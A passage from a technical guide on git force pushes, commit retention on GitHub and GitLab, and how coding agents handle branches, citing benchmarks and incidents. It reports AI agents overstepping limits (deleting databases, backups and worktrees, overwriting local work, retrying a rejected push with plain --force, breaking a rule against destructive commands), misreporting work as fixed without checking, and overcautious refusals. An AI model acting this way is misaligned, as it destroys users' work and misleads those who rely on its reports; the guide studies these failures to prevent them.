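### `--force-if-includes` and an explicit expected ID

`--force-if-includes` also checks that the tip of the remote-tracking branch is reachable from some entry in the local branch's reflog. The reflog of `feature` contains B, D, E and E′, and F is not reachable from any of them, so Git rejects the push.

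To pass the check properly, the developer could go back to E, rebase it onto `origin/feature`, and then rebase the result onto `main`. Git searches the log because the final branch contains only a copy of F, while an entry from between the two rebases still leads to F itself.

The check can reject a safe push or allow one that loses work. If the developer instead copies F onto E′ with `git cherry-pick`, the tests are on the branch, but Git rejects the push because no log entry leads to the original F. If the developer pulls F and then removes it with a careless reset, Git accepts the push because a log entry still leads to F.

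`--force-if-includes` does nothing without `--force-with-lease`. *Git: Force push safely with --force-with-lease and --force-if-includes* recommends always using both and suggests a shell alias because the full command is long. Setting `push.useForceIfIncludes` to true is another way to avoid forgetting `--force-if-includes`.

The most reliable form gives the expected ID explicitly (with D's ID in place of the letter):

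```
git push --force-with-lease=feature:D origin feature
```

This works only if the server's branch is still at D, regardless of where `origin/feature` points. The developer has to record D's ID before starting to rewrite, because reading it from `origin/feature` just before the push would bring back the problem with background fetches. The manual suggests marking the old position with a tag, which also keeps the old commits reachable. The manual describes every other form of the lease as still experimental.

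| Option | `origin/feature` still at D | Background fetch has moved it to F |
|---|---|---|
| `--force` | drops F | drops F |
| `--force-with-lease` | rejected | drops F |
| `--force-with-lease --force-if-includes` | rejected | rejected |
| `--force-with-lease=feature:D` | rejected | rejected |

The explicit form suits coding agents because they can easily record an ID and use it ten commands later. It also works for deletions. `git push --force-with-lease=feature:D origin :feature` deletes the server's branch only if it still points to D (in `:feature`, the empty space before the colon means "delete").

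A rejected lease is a reason to fetch and see what the server has. Adding `--force` to the same command, or a plus sign before the branch name, disables the lease and overwrites F.

### What a plain git server keeps

A server that runs only git normally has no reflogs, so only the two-week waiting period protects D and F. If the colleague pushed F more than two weeks before the force push, the next full garbage collection can delete F.

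Until then, an administrator can run `git branch login-tests F` in the server's repository. If nobody has the ID, `git fsck` there will list F as a dangling commit.

### What GitHub keeps

Hosting sites keep more than git does, mostly because their web pages link to old commits. GitHub creates a reference for every pull request, such as `refs/pull/7/head`, which ordinary clones don't fetch and users can't change. If somebody deletes the server's `feature` while it is at F, this reference still leads to D and F. GitHub offers a "Restore branch" button on closed pull requests, and anyone with read access can also get the commits with git:

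```
git fetch origin refs/pull/7/head
git branch login-tests FETCH_HEAD
```

A force push is harder to undo this way because an open pull request's reference follows the branch, so after the push the reference leads to E′ instead of F.

The repository's activity page helps here. It lists force pushes and branch deletions with the user who made each one, and shows what changed, according to GitHub's *Using the activity view to see changes to a repository*. GitHub's announcement of the page gives the example of finding a force push on a particular branch and comparing the repository before and after it. The records are also available to programs, and each includes the commit ID before and after the change, as a copy of GitHub's interface description, *openapi-github 0.1.0*, shows. For the force push in the example, the "before" ID is F. With the full ID, the developer can fetch F and give it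 a name again:

```
git fetch origin F
git push origin F:refs/heads/login-tests
```

Saidi, whose mistaken reset also reached GitHub, could probably have found the old commit this way too.

GitHub does not document how long F stays available. It does not say when it deletes unreachable commits, and its guides give no time limit for restoring a branch or for the activity records. A user who asked about the limit in *Is there an expiry time on restoring a deleted branch in a merged PR?* found only a second-hand support reply from 2013, which said that GitHub keeps pull request references indefinitely.

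The best evidence of how long GitHub keeps dropped commits comes from outside the company. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov took the IDs of dropped commits from a public archive of GitHub's event log and fetched the commits from GitHub. One from 2015 was still there ten years later. The scan covered force pushes since 2020 that only moved a branch back to an earlier commit, and it found thousands of passwords and access keys that still worked. Brizinov concludes that GitHub seems to keep such commits forever. The post doesn't report how many fetches failed, though, so it shows only that GitHub often keeps them for years.

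Force pushes are hard to count. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (Mockus, 2026) uses the same archive and estimates that 25% of 78 million public repositories have had at least one. It counts a push as forced when its "before" ID differs from the commit where the previous push left the branch. But Brizinov's scan worked because a force push records the dropped commit as its "before" ID, so the two IDs would match. Many of the mismatches may instead come from events missing from the archive. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compares successive archived copies of 111 million public repositories and finds commits missing from a later copy in 1.1% of them. That figure is probably too low because it leaves out commits pushed and removed between two copies.

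Forks, which are other users' copies of a repository on the same site, can also keep commits. The version of GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* for companies that run their own GitHub server explains that a single reference to a commit anywhere, including in a fork or a pull request, stops garbage collection from removing it. To remove the commit, an administrator has to delete those references, run garbage collection with pruning, and clear the cached pages.

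### What GitLab keeps

According to GitLab's *Housekeeping*, routine housekeeping deletes unreachable objects after two weeks. Manual pruning shortens the wait to 30 minutes, so a project administrator who presses "Prune unreachable objects" to save space could delete F on the day of the force push.

In practice, many commits last much longer, because GitLab creates hidden references to them under `refs/keep-around/`. GitLab's *Keep-around ref usage guidelines* list merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests), comments on a commit, and pipelines (automated test runs) as triggers. For a pipeline, GitLab keeps both the new commit and the branch's previous one. If the force push in the example starts a pipeline, GitLab therefore creates a reference to F, which the branch no longer leads to. That reference also protects D, because F links to D.

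A user's experiment in *What's the point of "prune unreachable objects"?* fits this description. After the user deleted a branch, pruning freed no space in a repository where pipelines had run, even after the pipelines were gone. Pruning did free space in a repository without pipelines.

Merge requests give similar protection. Bajao, a GitLab developer, explains in a commit message that GitLab deletes a merge request's own reference 14 days after the request closes, but first makes sure a keep-around reference protects the commit.

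Nobody outside GitLab can say when a keep-around reference will be removed. GitLab's *Stop creating keep-around refs* notes that users can't see or remove these references, and GitLab's *Keep Around Refs Working Group* lists a retention policy only as a future goal. GitLab wants fewer of them because they slow down busy repositories, so the protection they give commits may well shrink.

When someone first forks a project on GitLab, the server moves the shared objects into a common pool. It never deletes anything from that pool because a fork might depend on it. If F was on the server when that first fork was made, it stays in the pool even after every reference to it is gone.

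Lost commits may still be on the server months after a force push, so it is worth looking for them there. The hard part is usually finding the commit's ID, which may be in the output of the push, on a merge request or pipeline page, or in a colleague's log.

### Leaked passwords

For the same reason, a force push doesn't erase a leaked password. Rapaport and colleagues found about 75,000 repositories where rewriting had removed files with names that suggest passwords or keys, and the archive still had the old versions. Selecting files by name also catches harmless ones, but a manual check of a sample found real credentials. GitHub advises revoking the password first, which may make rewriting the history unnecessary. GitLab's *Reduce repository size* calls rewriting unsuitable for this purpose, because GitLab also caches file contents in its database. *Silent Success* (2026) describes deleting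 the whole remote repository and creating it again after a list of confidential terms reached a server by mistake, since nobody could say how long the host would keep the old commits. Deleting the repository wouldn't have removed copies in other people's clones.

### Refusing the push on the server

The lease depends on the person or agent pushing to use it. A setting on the server applies to everyone. On a plain git server, an administrator can run these commands in the repository:

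```
git config receive.denyNonFastForwards true
git config receive.denyDeletes true
```

`receive.denyNonFastForwards` rejects any update to a branch that isn't a fast-forward, and `receive.denyDeletes` rejects deletions. `--force` can't override either setting. If an administrator sets only the first, an agent whose force push fails can still run `git push origin --delete feature` and then `git push origin feature`, because neither deleting nor creating a branch requires a force option. The result for F is the same as if the force push had succeeded.

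Hosting sites offer similar rules for individual branches. According to GitLab's *Protected branches*, GitLab protects a project's default branch, usually `main`, from the start, and by default nobody can force-push to a protected branch. According to an archived version of the same guide, git commands can't delete a protected branch, but users with at least the Maintainer role can delete one on the website or through GitLab's API. So an agent with a Maintainer's access token could delete the branch, though not with `git push`. According to the same version, if several rules match a branch, the most permissive one applies, so a strict rule for `release-1` has no effect if there is a looser rule for `release-*`.

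GitHub protects a branch only after someone adds a protection rule. On both GitHub and GitLab, people with enough access can turn protection off, and both companies' instructions for rewriting history tell them to do so temporarily. On GitLab's paid plans, the owners of a top-level group can set rules for all its projects that no one can change from within a project. This is useful if an agent has administrator rights in one project but not in the group.

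In the example, protecting `main` would not have saved F, which was on `feature`. Many teams leave feature branches unprotected so that members can rebase them before merging. A team can still protect any feature branch that two people or agents share, and have them add new commits instead of rewriting old ones until the branch is ready to merge.

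## How well coding agents reason about branches and commits

Current coding agents are good at finding lost commits once someone tells them that work is missing. There is much less evidence on whether they avoid putting commits at risk. The most direct study of how language models plan git commands used models that were old by December 2026, and most newer benchmarks measure something slightly different. The rest of the evidence comes from AI companies' own tests and from people whose agents made a mistake.

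### Planning git commands in advance

In *Git-Assistant*, Garrachón Ruiz, de la Rosa and Borrajo (2026) tested whether a language model can turn a plain-English request into the right git commands. They built a local repository and a second one to act as the server. `main` was the same in both. Of the other branches, one was behind the server's version, one was ahead, one had diverged, and two existed in only one repository. Uncommitted changes in the working tree blocked a direct switch to three of the branches.

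The researchers wrote 25 requests for jobs such as merging, rebasing and tagging, and GPT-4o reworded each one four times, producing 100. For a harder set of 100, they used repositories from a program that imitated several developers committing, merging and pushing at random. They wrote a correct series of commands for each request by hand and ran it. An attempt counted as accurate only if the local branches, the server's branches, the tags and the working files all matched the result.

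The researchers compared three setups. In the first, the model received only the request. In the second, it also received the repository's state, including the modified files, the commit graph and how each branch compared with its counterpart on the server. In the third, the model translated the request into goals, such as having `master` merged into `feature_1`, and a planner found the commands to reach them. The planner was a conventional search program with rules for what each git command requires and changes.

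| Model | Repositories | Request only | With repository state | Goals for a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | hand-made | 12% | 19% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | random | 12% | 16% | 59% |
| o4-mini | hand-made | 19% | 24% | 34% |
| o4-mini | random | 9% | 26% | 42% |

These percentages don't measure what agents can do now, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o4-mini from 2025. The models also had to write all their commands before any ran, whereas a coding agent can read an error message and try something else.

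In the hand-made repositories, about 90% of GPT-4o's errors in the first two setups came from commands that git blocks when there are uncommitted changes, mostly branch switches. In the login-page example, an uncommitted paragraph in `README.md` would block a switch from `main` to `feature`. The planner avoided this kind of error by running `git stash` first.

Git's refusal is dangerous only if a script ignores the error and continues. If the next command is `git reset --hard D`, meant for `feature`, it moves `main` to D instead and destroys the paragraph.

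A planner can guarantee that its commands will work, but not that they do what the user meant. With o4-mini, the planner's commands almost always ran without errors, but most of the results were still wrong. The researchers found that the model often made its own choices about how to leave the working tree, especially when there were stashes.

*GitGoodBench* (Lindenbauer, Bogomolov and Zharov, 2025), an older benchmark now mainly of historical interest, tested GPT-4o on resolving merge conflicts, tidying a series of commits with an interactive rebase, and dividing a large set of changes into sensible commits. The model solved 13% of the merge tasks, 27% of the rebase tasks and 23% of the commit-splitting tasks, or 21% overall. It had special tools for each task because it made no meaningful progress in early trials with only a terminal. One difficulty was that commands such as `git rebase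 -i` wait for someone to edit a file.

For the last two types, a language model compared the agent's history with the original developers' history twice, reversing the order the second time. The agent passed only if the model judged its history better both times. A history as good as the original counted as a failure, so the low scores don't mean that GPT-4o damaged three out of four repositories.

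*AtomicCommitBench* (2026) gives newer models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, a task similar to the third type. It withholds the `.git` folder, so it tests how well agents group changes, not how they handle references.

### Recovering lost commits

The best results for 2026 models come from Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. In one of them, `fix-git`, the agent must recover commits lost from a detached `HEAD`, according to the task list in *No More, No Less* (2026). Commit X in the earlier example was lost the same way.

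In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 19 combinations of a model and an agent program, with models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On average, the agents completed `fix-git` in 98.3% of runs, and in 95.0% after the researchers corrected faults in the task, a difference too small to mean much. Nearly all of these agents could therefore find a commit that no branch leads to, as Claude Code did for Saidi.

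`fix-git` normally gives the agent a lot of help. The instructions mention that changes disappeared after a checkout and that the agent should find and merge them. `fix-git` doesn't test whether an agent that has just made a commit would create a branch before switching away.

Terminal-Bench's other git tasks provide less evidence. Agents completed `configure-git-webserver` in about half of runs, but that task is about setting up a server, and its tests and reference solution needed repairs. `git-leak-recovery` would better test whether agents understand how git deletes objects, because the agent has to find a secret in a repository's history and then remove it. Buchanan and colleagues don't give a pass rate for this task because they report rates only for tasks they changed.

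MettleBench, the benchmark in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), includes a harder task in which several teammates' unmerged branches have been deleted and someone has committed passwords to the repository. The agent has to recover the lost commits and remove every trace of the passwords, including from unreachable objects.

An agent has to create references to the teammates' commits before it removes the passwords. Removing the passwords ends with pruning, which deletes all unreachable objects, including the commits the agent was supposed to recover. The instructions mention both jobs but not the conflict between them.

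One of the task's seven checks is whether the lost commits are reachable from references again, with their contents and history intact. This is close to an ideal test of whether an agent can distinguish a reference from the commits it leads to. Zhuang and colleagues don't report results for this task alone. Across all 82 tasks in the benchmark, success rates for seven models ranged from 28.0% (Kimi K2.5) to 73.2% (Qwen3.7-Max), but few of those tasks involve git history.

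The paper is mainly about a tool that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work. The tool's snapshots leave out the contents of `.git`. It copies repositories in subfolders separately, but not a repository in the workspace's top folder. If an agent working in that top-level repository resets `feature` from E to D and then rewinds to before the reset, the tool restores E's version of `login.py` but leaves `feature` pointing to D, so E's edit looks like an uncommitted change.

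### When benchmark designers leave the answer in the repository

Benchmark designers also have to understand reachability. Many coding tasks come from real projects where a later commit contains the correct fix, so the designers have to keep the agent from finding that commit.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the preparation for one set of tasks removed the remote `origin` from many repositories but left the later commits in place, so agents could use a pull request number from the task description to find the fix. After the designers removed the later history, none of the eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 percentage points. Agents had probably solved some of the tasks earlier by finding the answer in the history.

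Deleting references doesn't fully hide later commits from an agent. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) points out that `git show` can still display a commit if the agent has its ID. The researchers therefore ran `git gc --prune=now` and then checked whether any later commits remained. This check stopped 12 runs before they started. The cause may have been old reflog entries, which protect commits even from `--prune=now`.

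### What the scores leave out

Git-Assistant compares final states without checking whether commits no longer on any branch can still be found. Suppose two agents both delete `feature` by mistake, and one of them then clears the reflogs and runs `git gc --prune=now`. Both get the same score, although one command can undo the first agent's mistake and the second agent has destroyed commit E.

The comparison also doesn't cover stashes, so an agent could run `git stash clear`, which drops every stash, and still get full marks. The planner has no action for deleting a branch, so its high score doesn't show that it would delete branches safely.

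Other tests record whether an agent ran a dangerous command, not whether it lost anything. *OctoBench* (2026) includes cases where an agent's standing instructions prohibit destructive git commands and the user asks for one. In one case, the model Doubao-Seed-1.8 broke the rule by running `git stash` and then `git reset --hard HEAD~3`. But the three commits would still have been in the reflog, and the stash would have saved edits to tracked files. The model then recommended `git clean -fd`, which was riskier because it deletes untracked files, and a plain `git stash` doesn't save those.

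To test whether coding agents lose users' work, OpenAI's researchers add a user's changes to the files an agent is working on and check whether the agent overwrites them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for preserving the changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, scored 0.83. Both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly. The researchers placed the changes where they were likely to cause trouble, so agents probably overwrite work less often in ordinary use.

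The test exists because of a weakness reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made. In response, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. This training protects work that git may have no copy of, but it doesn't show whether an agent can tell which commits would be at risk if a branch were deleted.

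Newer models may be more careful in general. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, including ones that lose data. OpenAI tested this in web browsing and professional computer work, so the result is only indirect evidence about git.

A better test would start with a repository like the login-page example, where E is only on `feature` and `README.md` has an uncommitted paragraph. It would give the agent an ordinary request, such as tidying up the branches. It would then check whether E is reachable from a reference, is only in a log or is gone, and separately whether the paragraph is still there. It would also need to check the server in the same way.

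### Commits that deleted every file

Reports from real projects fill some of this gap by describing what people lost and whether they recovered it. In August 2026, a developer writing on the blog of the software company Karakun described how Claude Code had emptied two `main` branches.

The developer had asked for a script to clean up a configuration file. The agent wrote a script with a bug, then a test for the script, but loading the script for the test also ran it. The script cloned two repositories, damaged the configuration file in each, committed the result and pushed it to `main`.

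The agent then tried to undo the damage in shallow clones that contained only the latest commit. It ran `git revert --no-commit HEAD`, which stages the opposite of a commit's changes. In the login-page example, C edits only `README.md`, so reverting it in a full clone restores the previous version of that file. A shallow clone with only C has no parent to compare it with, so git treats C as having added every file, and reverting it deletes them all:

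```
    A---B---C---R      main (R contains no files)
```

The agent committed and pushed without looking at the staged changes. The new commits deleted 151 files from one `main` branch and 723 from the other.

No commits were at risk. The commit that deletes everything, R in the diagram, has C as its parent, so every earlier snapshot stayed reachable from `main`. This also made the push a fast-forward, so a server that rejects only force pushes and branch deletions would have accepted it. Requiring a pull request for `main` would have stopped it. The agent later restored both projects from full clones.

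The more serious risk was to the live website. One of the pushes triggered a deployment through Vercel, a hosting service, and the agent reported that everything was fixed without checking for this. The build failed, so the old site stayed up. If the build had succeeded, the empty version could have replaced the site, even though all of its files were safe in the git history.

Two weeks later, in another repository, the agent amended a commit and pushed it with `--force-with-lease`. Git rejected the push, and the agent tried again with plain `--force` without checking the server first. The push replaced only the agent's own earlier commit, so it did no damage.

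### Work that git never had

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, a user describes a much worse outcome. The user had worked on a personal project for almost a year, and the local folder was months ahead of the public repository. The user gave Codex a link to that repository, warned that its code was outdated, and asked whether Codex could update from it or use it. By the user's account, Codex copied the old version over the newer local work.

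The user had no backup, and searched the reflog, the stashes, the output of `git fsck`, the editor's history and the disk without finding anything useful.

The post doesn't make clear why git had nothing to recover. The user may never have committed the newer work, or the agent may have replaced the project's `.git` folder with the one from the clone, which would have removed the local objects and logs. Running `git reflog` soon afterwards would have helped to tell which had happened. If its oldest entry was the recent clone, the folder had been replaced.

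The number of files or branches that disappear is a poor measure of the damage. In the Karakun case, 874 files disappeared from `main`, and the agent could restore all of them. The Codex user may not have lost any branches, but had to start rewriting months of work.

Agents can also describe git correctly and miss what the user has lost. Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees* describes an agent that force-removed worktrees containing uncommitted work, then reassured the developer that branches survive. The branches and their commits did survive, but the lost work had never been committed. By contrast, the agent that made a backup branch before running filter-repo overestimated how well a second branch would protect commits.

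Sometimes the agent acts on the wrong thing. In a case from OpenAI's staff, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others and force-removed worktrees there. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work might be lost. Anthropic's internal log of agents' mistakes includes deleting branches on a server after misinterpreting an instruction.

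### How often agents lose work

A single report can show that a mistake is possible and, if it includes the commands, how it happened, but not how often agents make it. People are more likely to write about losing a year's work than about an agent correctly deleting ten merged branches. Some losses also go unreported because nobody notices them. Users can get the details wrong too, as Saidi did when he described a reset branch as deleted.

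The developer in the Karakun case repeated parts of the incident in test repositories. In all five runs of the original task, the agent wrote a script that was safe to load and checked its output, so the runs never reached the mistaken revert. Five successes are also compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 0% to about 52%, using a standard 95% confidence interval.

In another test, the agent's instructions required a pull request for changes to `main`. The developer then described an emergency in which a bad commit had broken the live system. The agent pushed directly to `main` in two of seven runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Both pushes were correct reverts, so the test measured whether the agent would follow a rule under pressure rather than whether it understood git.

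OpenAI has far more data, from simulations based on its employees' use of coding agents. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were seriously unwanted more often than GPT-5.5's, although the rate was low for both. Such actions include deleting data without permission, but also disabling monitoring and uploading private files, so the results don't give a separate rate for lost commits.

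## What a request to delete, reset or back up a branch refers to

Some mistakes with branches happen because the agent misreads the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only local branches.

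"The feature branch" can mean the name, the commits it leads to, the files in those commits, or the server's copy. A git command may change one of these without changing the others. The state of the repository often shows which one the user means, or that the choice makes no difference.

The examples below start from the original login-page repository. `feature` is at E, both `origin/feature` and the server's `feature` are at D, and `main` is at C everywhere.

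### "Delete the feature branch"

| What the user may want gone | Command | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| the local name | `git branch -d feature` | fails, because `origin/feature` lacks E |
| the local name and the unfinished work | `git branch -D feature` | only log entries lead to E |
| the server's copy | `git push origin --delete feature` | the local `feature` still leads to D and E |
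| both copies | the last two commands | only log entries lead to D and E |
| the login page, if `main` already has it | `git revert` on `main` | `login.py` disappears from `main`, and the branch stays |

Erasing a leaked password is a different job, and none of these commands does it.

If `main` already contained E, the agent could delete the local name without asking, and mention that the server still has a copy. Deleting the server's copy affects other people, so the agent should do that only if the user has mentioned the server or asked for both.

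In the example, no other branch contains E, and the user may have forgotten about it. The agent should ask a question that names the commit, such as "`feature` has one commit that isn't on the server, 'Edit login.py'. Should I push it first or discard it?" A general "Are you sure?" wouldn't tell the user about the commit. If the user has already said to throw the login page away, the agent can use `-D` without asking.

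An agent that tries `-d` and gets an error shouldn't switch to `-D` automatically. Simplified Guide's *How to delete a local Git branch* advises stopping there unless nobody needs the commits.

### "Clean up old branches"

"Old" has several meanings here, and each leads to a different list:

| Meaning of "old" | How to find or remove them |
|---|---|
| merged into `main` | `git branch --merged main`, then `git branch -d` |
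| untouched for months | `git branch --sort=committerdate`, then a person chooses |
| no longer on the server | `git fetch --prune`, then look for "gone" in `git branch -vv` |
| outdated remote-tracking branches | `git remote prune origin` |
| finished branches on the server | `git push origin --delete`, with each name |

Only the first list gives any information about whether the commits are safe. It still needs some care, because it includes `main` itself and any new branch that nobody has committed to yet.

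A branch that nobody has touched for months may hold an abandoned experiment or the only copy of work the user plans to finish. Deleting such a branch by mistake is especially risky because its reflog entries may already have expired.

If the branches are on a server, the agent also has to find out whose they are. Anthropic's list of honest mistakes agents make includes believing that a branch is the agent's own when it isn't. The latest commit's author is a useful clue to who still needs the branch, but not proof.

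Listing each candidate branch with its date and the commits found only on it is therefore a good first step. The agent can then delete the merged local branches and ask about the rest. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Code's safety classifier, a separate model that reviews commands before they run, are stricter. Under them, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch. That seems too cautious for merged local branches, since git prints the commit ID of each branch it deletes and the user can restore the branch from that ID in a few seconds.

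A short approval can leave unclear what should be deleted, as in Mergify's case of the 29 deleted worktrees. Alexandre Gaubert asked an agent to remove one stale worktree. It did, then offered to remove the others he didn't "need anymore", and he told it to go ahead. He expected it to look through them and perhaps show him a list. Instead, it ran a loop to remove them all with `--force`, which it had needed for the stale worktree because that worktree's folder was already missing. Without `--force`, git would have kept every worktree with uncommitted changes.

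### "Reset main to match the server"

The user may want the newest commits from the server, or may want to discard local differences. To get the newest commits, the agent can run `git fetch` and then `git merge --ff-only origin/main` on `main`. To discard local differences, it would use `git reset --hard origin/main`.

Two commands usually decide the matter after a fetch:

```
git status
git log origin/main..main
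```

If the first command shows no local changes or untracked files and the second prints nothing, both readings lead to the same commit and the same files, so the agent can use the merge without asking. If the second command lists commits, the merge can't make `main` match the server, and a reset would remove those commits from the branch. Creating another branch at `main`'s current commit before the reset keeps them.

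Uncommitted changes are the reason to stop and ask. If the user wants to keep them, `git reset --keep origin/main` is the safer command.

The agent also has to check that the user asked for a reset at all. In *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports a reset they hadn't asked for. The agent was running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, with automatic execution switched on. For this kind of mistake, Anthropic's classifier is instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question and not as permission to act.

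### "Undo the last commit"

The `git reset` manual has several examples that match this request. The developer may have misspelled the commit message, committed too early, committed to the wrong branch or decided that the work is bad. In most of these cases, the developer wants to keep the edits.

| What the user wants | Command |
|---|---|
| to correct the commit | `git reset --soft HEAD^`, edit, then commit again |
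| to move the commit to a new branch | `git branch topic/wip`, then `git reset --keep HEAD^` |
| to discard the commit and its edits | `git reset --keep HEAD^` |
| to cancel a commit that others already have | `git revert HEAD` |

`git branch -r --contains HEAD` lists the remote-tracking branches that include the last commit. On `feature`, it prints nothing, because nobody has pushed E. The agent can run the soft reset, which leaves E's edit staged. If the user also wanted the edit gone, removing it takes one more command.

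On `main`, the same check lists `origin/main`, since the server already has C. Git's reset manual warns against permanently dropping commits that someone else has received. `git revert HEAD` is better here because it leaves C in the history.

The last commit may not be the user's own. If a pull has just brought in a colleague's commit, "undo" probably refers to the pull. The manual recommends `git reset --merge ORIG_HEAD` to undo a pull while keeping local changes.

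The commit message can help too. In another of the manual's examples, a developer interrupted by an urgent bug commits half-finished files as "snapshot WIP" (work in progress) and later undoes that commit to continue working. An agent that used `--hard` here would remove the files the developer wanted back, although the commit would still contain them for as long as git kept it.

### "Make a backup first"

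The right backup depends on what the agent is about to do. A second name for the old commit is enough before a rebase, but the backup has to be outside the repository if the next command deletes objects.

| Backup | Original branch deleted or reset | `git filter-repo` rewrites everything | Repository folder deleted | Disk fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second branch | survives | lost | lost | lost |
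| tag | survives | lost | lost | lost |
| written-down commit ID | works until git deletes the commit | useless | useless | useless |
| bundle outside the folder | survives | survives | survives | survives if on another disk |
| separate clone | survives | survives | survives | survives if on another disk |
| new branch on a server | survives | survives | survives | survives |

A tag is a slightly better backup than a branch before a rebase, because `git history` and `git rebase --update-refs` can move the backup branch along with the original but don't move tags. However, a fetch that prunes tags can delete the tag.

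A bundle is a single file that contains references and the objects they lead to:

```
git bundle create ../login-backup.bundle --all
git bundle verify ../login-backup.bundle
```

`git clone ../login-backup.bundle restored` turns the bundle file back into a repository. According to Git's manual for `git bundle`, the file doesn't include the index, the working tree, the stash, or the repository's settings or hooks (scripts that git runs at certain points). `git bundle` also needs a reference rather than a bare commit ID, so to save a commit that can be found only through a log, the developer first has to create a branch or tag that points to it.

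An ordinary clone copies less than a bundle made with `--all`, because it takes the source's branches and tags but not its remote-tracking branches. If the server has deleted `feature` and only `origin/feature` leads to D, a clone of the developer's repository may not include D, while the bundle does. A linked worktree doesn't count as a separate clone.

To back up to a server, the agent should push under a new name:

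```
git push origin feature:refs/heads/backup/login-page
```

Pushing a backup under a new branch name needs no force option and doesn't move the server's `feature`. `git push --mirror` can delete branches on the server, although its name suggests a backup. Everyone with access to the server's repository can read a pushed backup, which may matter if the commits are private.

None of the backups in the table includes the uncommitted paragraph in `README.md`. An agent could commit it to a temporary branch or copy the file elsewhere. `git stash` is risky for files in use, because it takes the changes out of the working tree. In *Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands*, a user reports that an agent ran `git stash push -u` on a remote machine. The `-u` option includes untracked files, so git stashed credential files that the application needed and removed them from the disk.

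Copying the whole project folder includes uncommitted files, stashes and logs. Git's bundle manual discourages it because another program might write to the repository during the copy and leave the copy corrupted. It can work if no other program is using the repository. Cloud syncing is worse because it keeps copying while people work. Text proposed for Git's list of frequently asked questions warns that syncing any part of a repository can cause missing objects and broken references.

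A backup should also be somewhere the agent's next command can't reach. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* describes a case outside git. Cursor's agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company, in a single call to its hosting provider. The call also deleted the backups, which were on the same storage volume. According to Hyrax (2026), the provider later restored the data from a separate set of backups that the agent had no access to. A backup branch has the same weakness if it is in a repository that filter-repo is about to rewrite, because the command can rewrite the backup too.

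### Too much caution and too little

An agent can mistake a branch name for the commits it points to. Suppose the team has merged `feature` normally, so commits D and E are reachable from `main`. Deleting the name `feature` loses no commits, but an overcautious agent might refuse, warn about permanent data loss or create a backup branch that someone must later delete. Needless warnings also make the necessary ones less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Gaubert admits that he had been approving commands without reading them.

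The opposite mistake is to treat every branch name as disposable because a branch is only a pointer. It is only a pointer, but in the example it may be all that keeps git from eventually deleting E. This mistake does more harm than the first, because the user may not look for the work until git has deleted it.

To avoid either mistake, an agent has to check what else leads to the commits on this particular branch, because knowing what a branch is isn't enough.

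### A check before deleting or moving a reference

The check takes five steps and usually a few seconds:

1. Write down the reference's full name and which repository it is in. `git show-ref feature` lists every local match with its ID, for example `refs/heads/feature` and `refs/remotes/origin/feature`. It also reveals a tag called `feature`, which matters because many git commands choose the tag when a tag and a branch share a name. For the server's branch, `git ls-remote origin refs/heads/feature` gives the current position.
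2. List the exclusive commits, using the `git rev-list` test with the full name. If several references are going, test them together.
3. Look for other holders. `git for-each-ref --contains`, followed by the commit's ID, lists the local references that lead to it. A remote-tracking branch that the next fetch may prune is a weak holder. If the team squashes its merges, compare the contents too. If the command also changes files or removes a worktree, run `git status` there.
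4. Record the old commit ID in full, somewhere the user will see it.
5. Afterwards, report what moved and how to restore it.

If step 2 lists commits and the user hasn't clearly agreed to lose them, the agent should ask or put a tag on the last one. After deleting `feature` with the user's agreement, a good report would be:

> I deleted the local branch `feature`, which was at E. No other branch contains E, and the server's `feature` is still at D. Running `git branch feature E` will restore the local branch, but only until git cleans up E, so this isn't a long-term option.

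A real report would give the full commit ID instead of E. "Branch deleted" alone would omit the information the user needs to undo a mistake.

### Rules by command and rules by effect

Users can't supervise every check, so they give agents standing rules, such as bans on particular commands. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database later quoted a rule that forbids destructive git commands, such as force pushes and hard resets, unless the user explicitly requests them. HotHardware reports that, according to the founder, the rule matches Cursor's own instructions and the project's rules.

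The best argument for such a rule is that an ordinary program can enforce it by comparing each command with a list, without analysing the repository or relying on a model's judgement. A ban on hard resets also protects uncommitted files, which a reachability test doesn't cover.

These benefits are much weaker if the list is only text in the agent's instructions. In the Cursor forum thread *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, someone suggests adding a rule that names `git restore`, `git reset --hard` and `git clean`, but says it is no guarantee. The agent in that thread had used `git restore`, which isn't among the examples in the rule that the PocketOS agent quoted. Lists tend to have such gaps because git offers several ways to do the same thing.

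The other approach is to judge a command by which commits would become unreachable. This test gives the same result for `git branch -D`, `git update-ref -d` and a script that calls either, and it allows harmless deletions. However, the agent must know which references the command will change and check them just before running it.

The two approaches give different results for three common operations:

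| Operation | Rule by command | Rule by effect |
|---|---|---|
| `git branch -D` on a merged branch | blocks it if `-D` is on the list | allows it |
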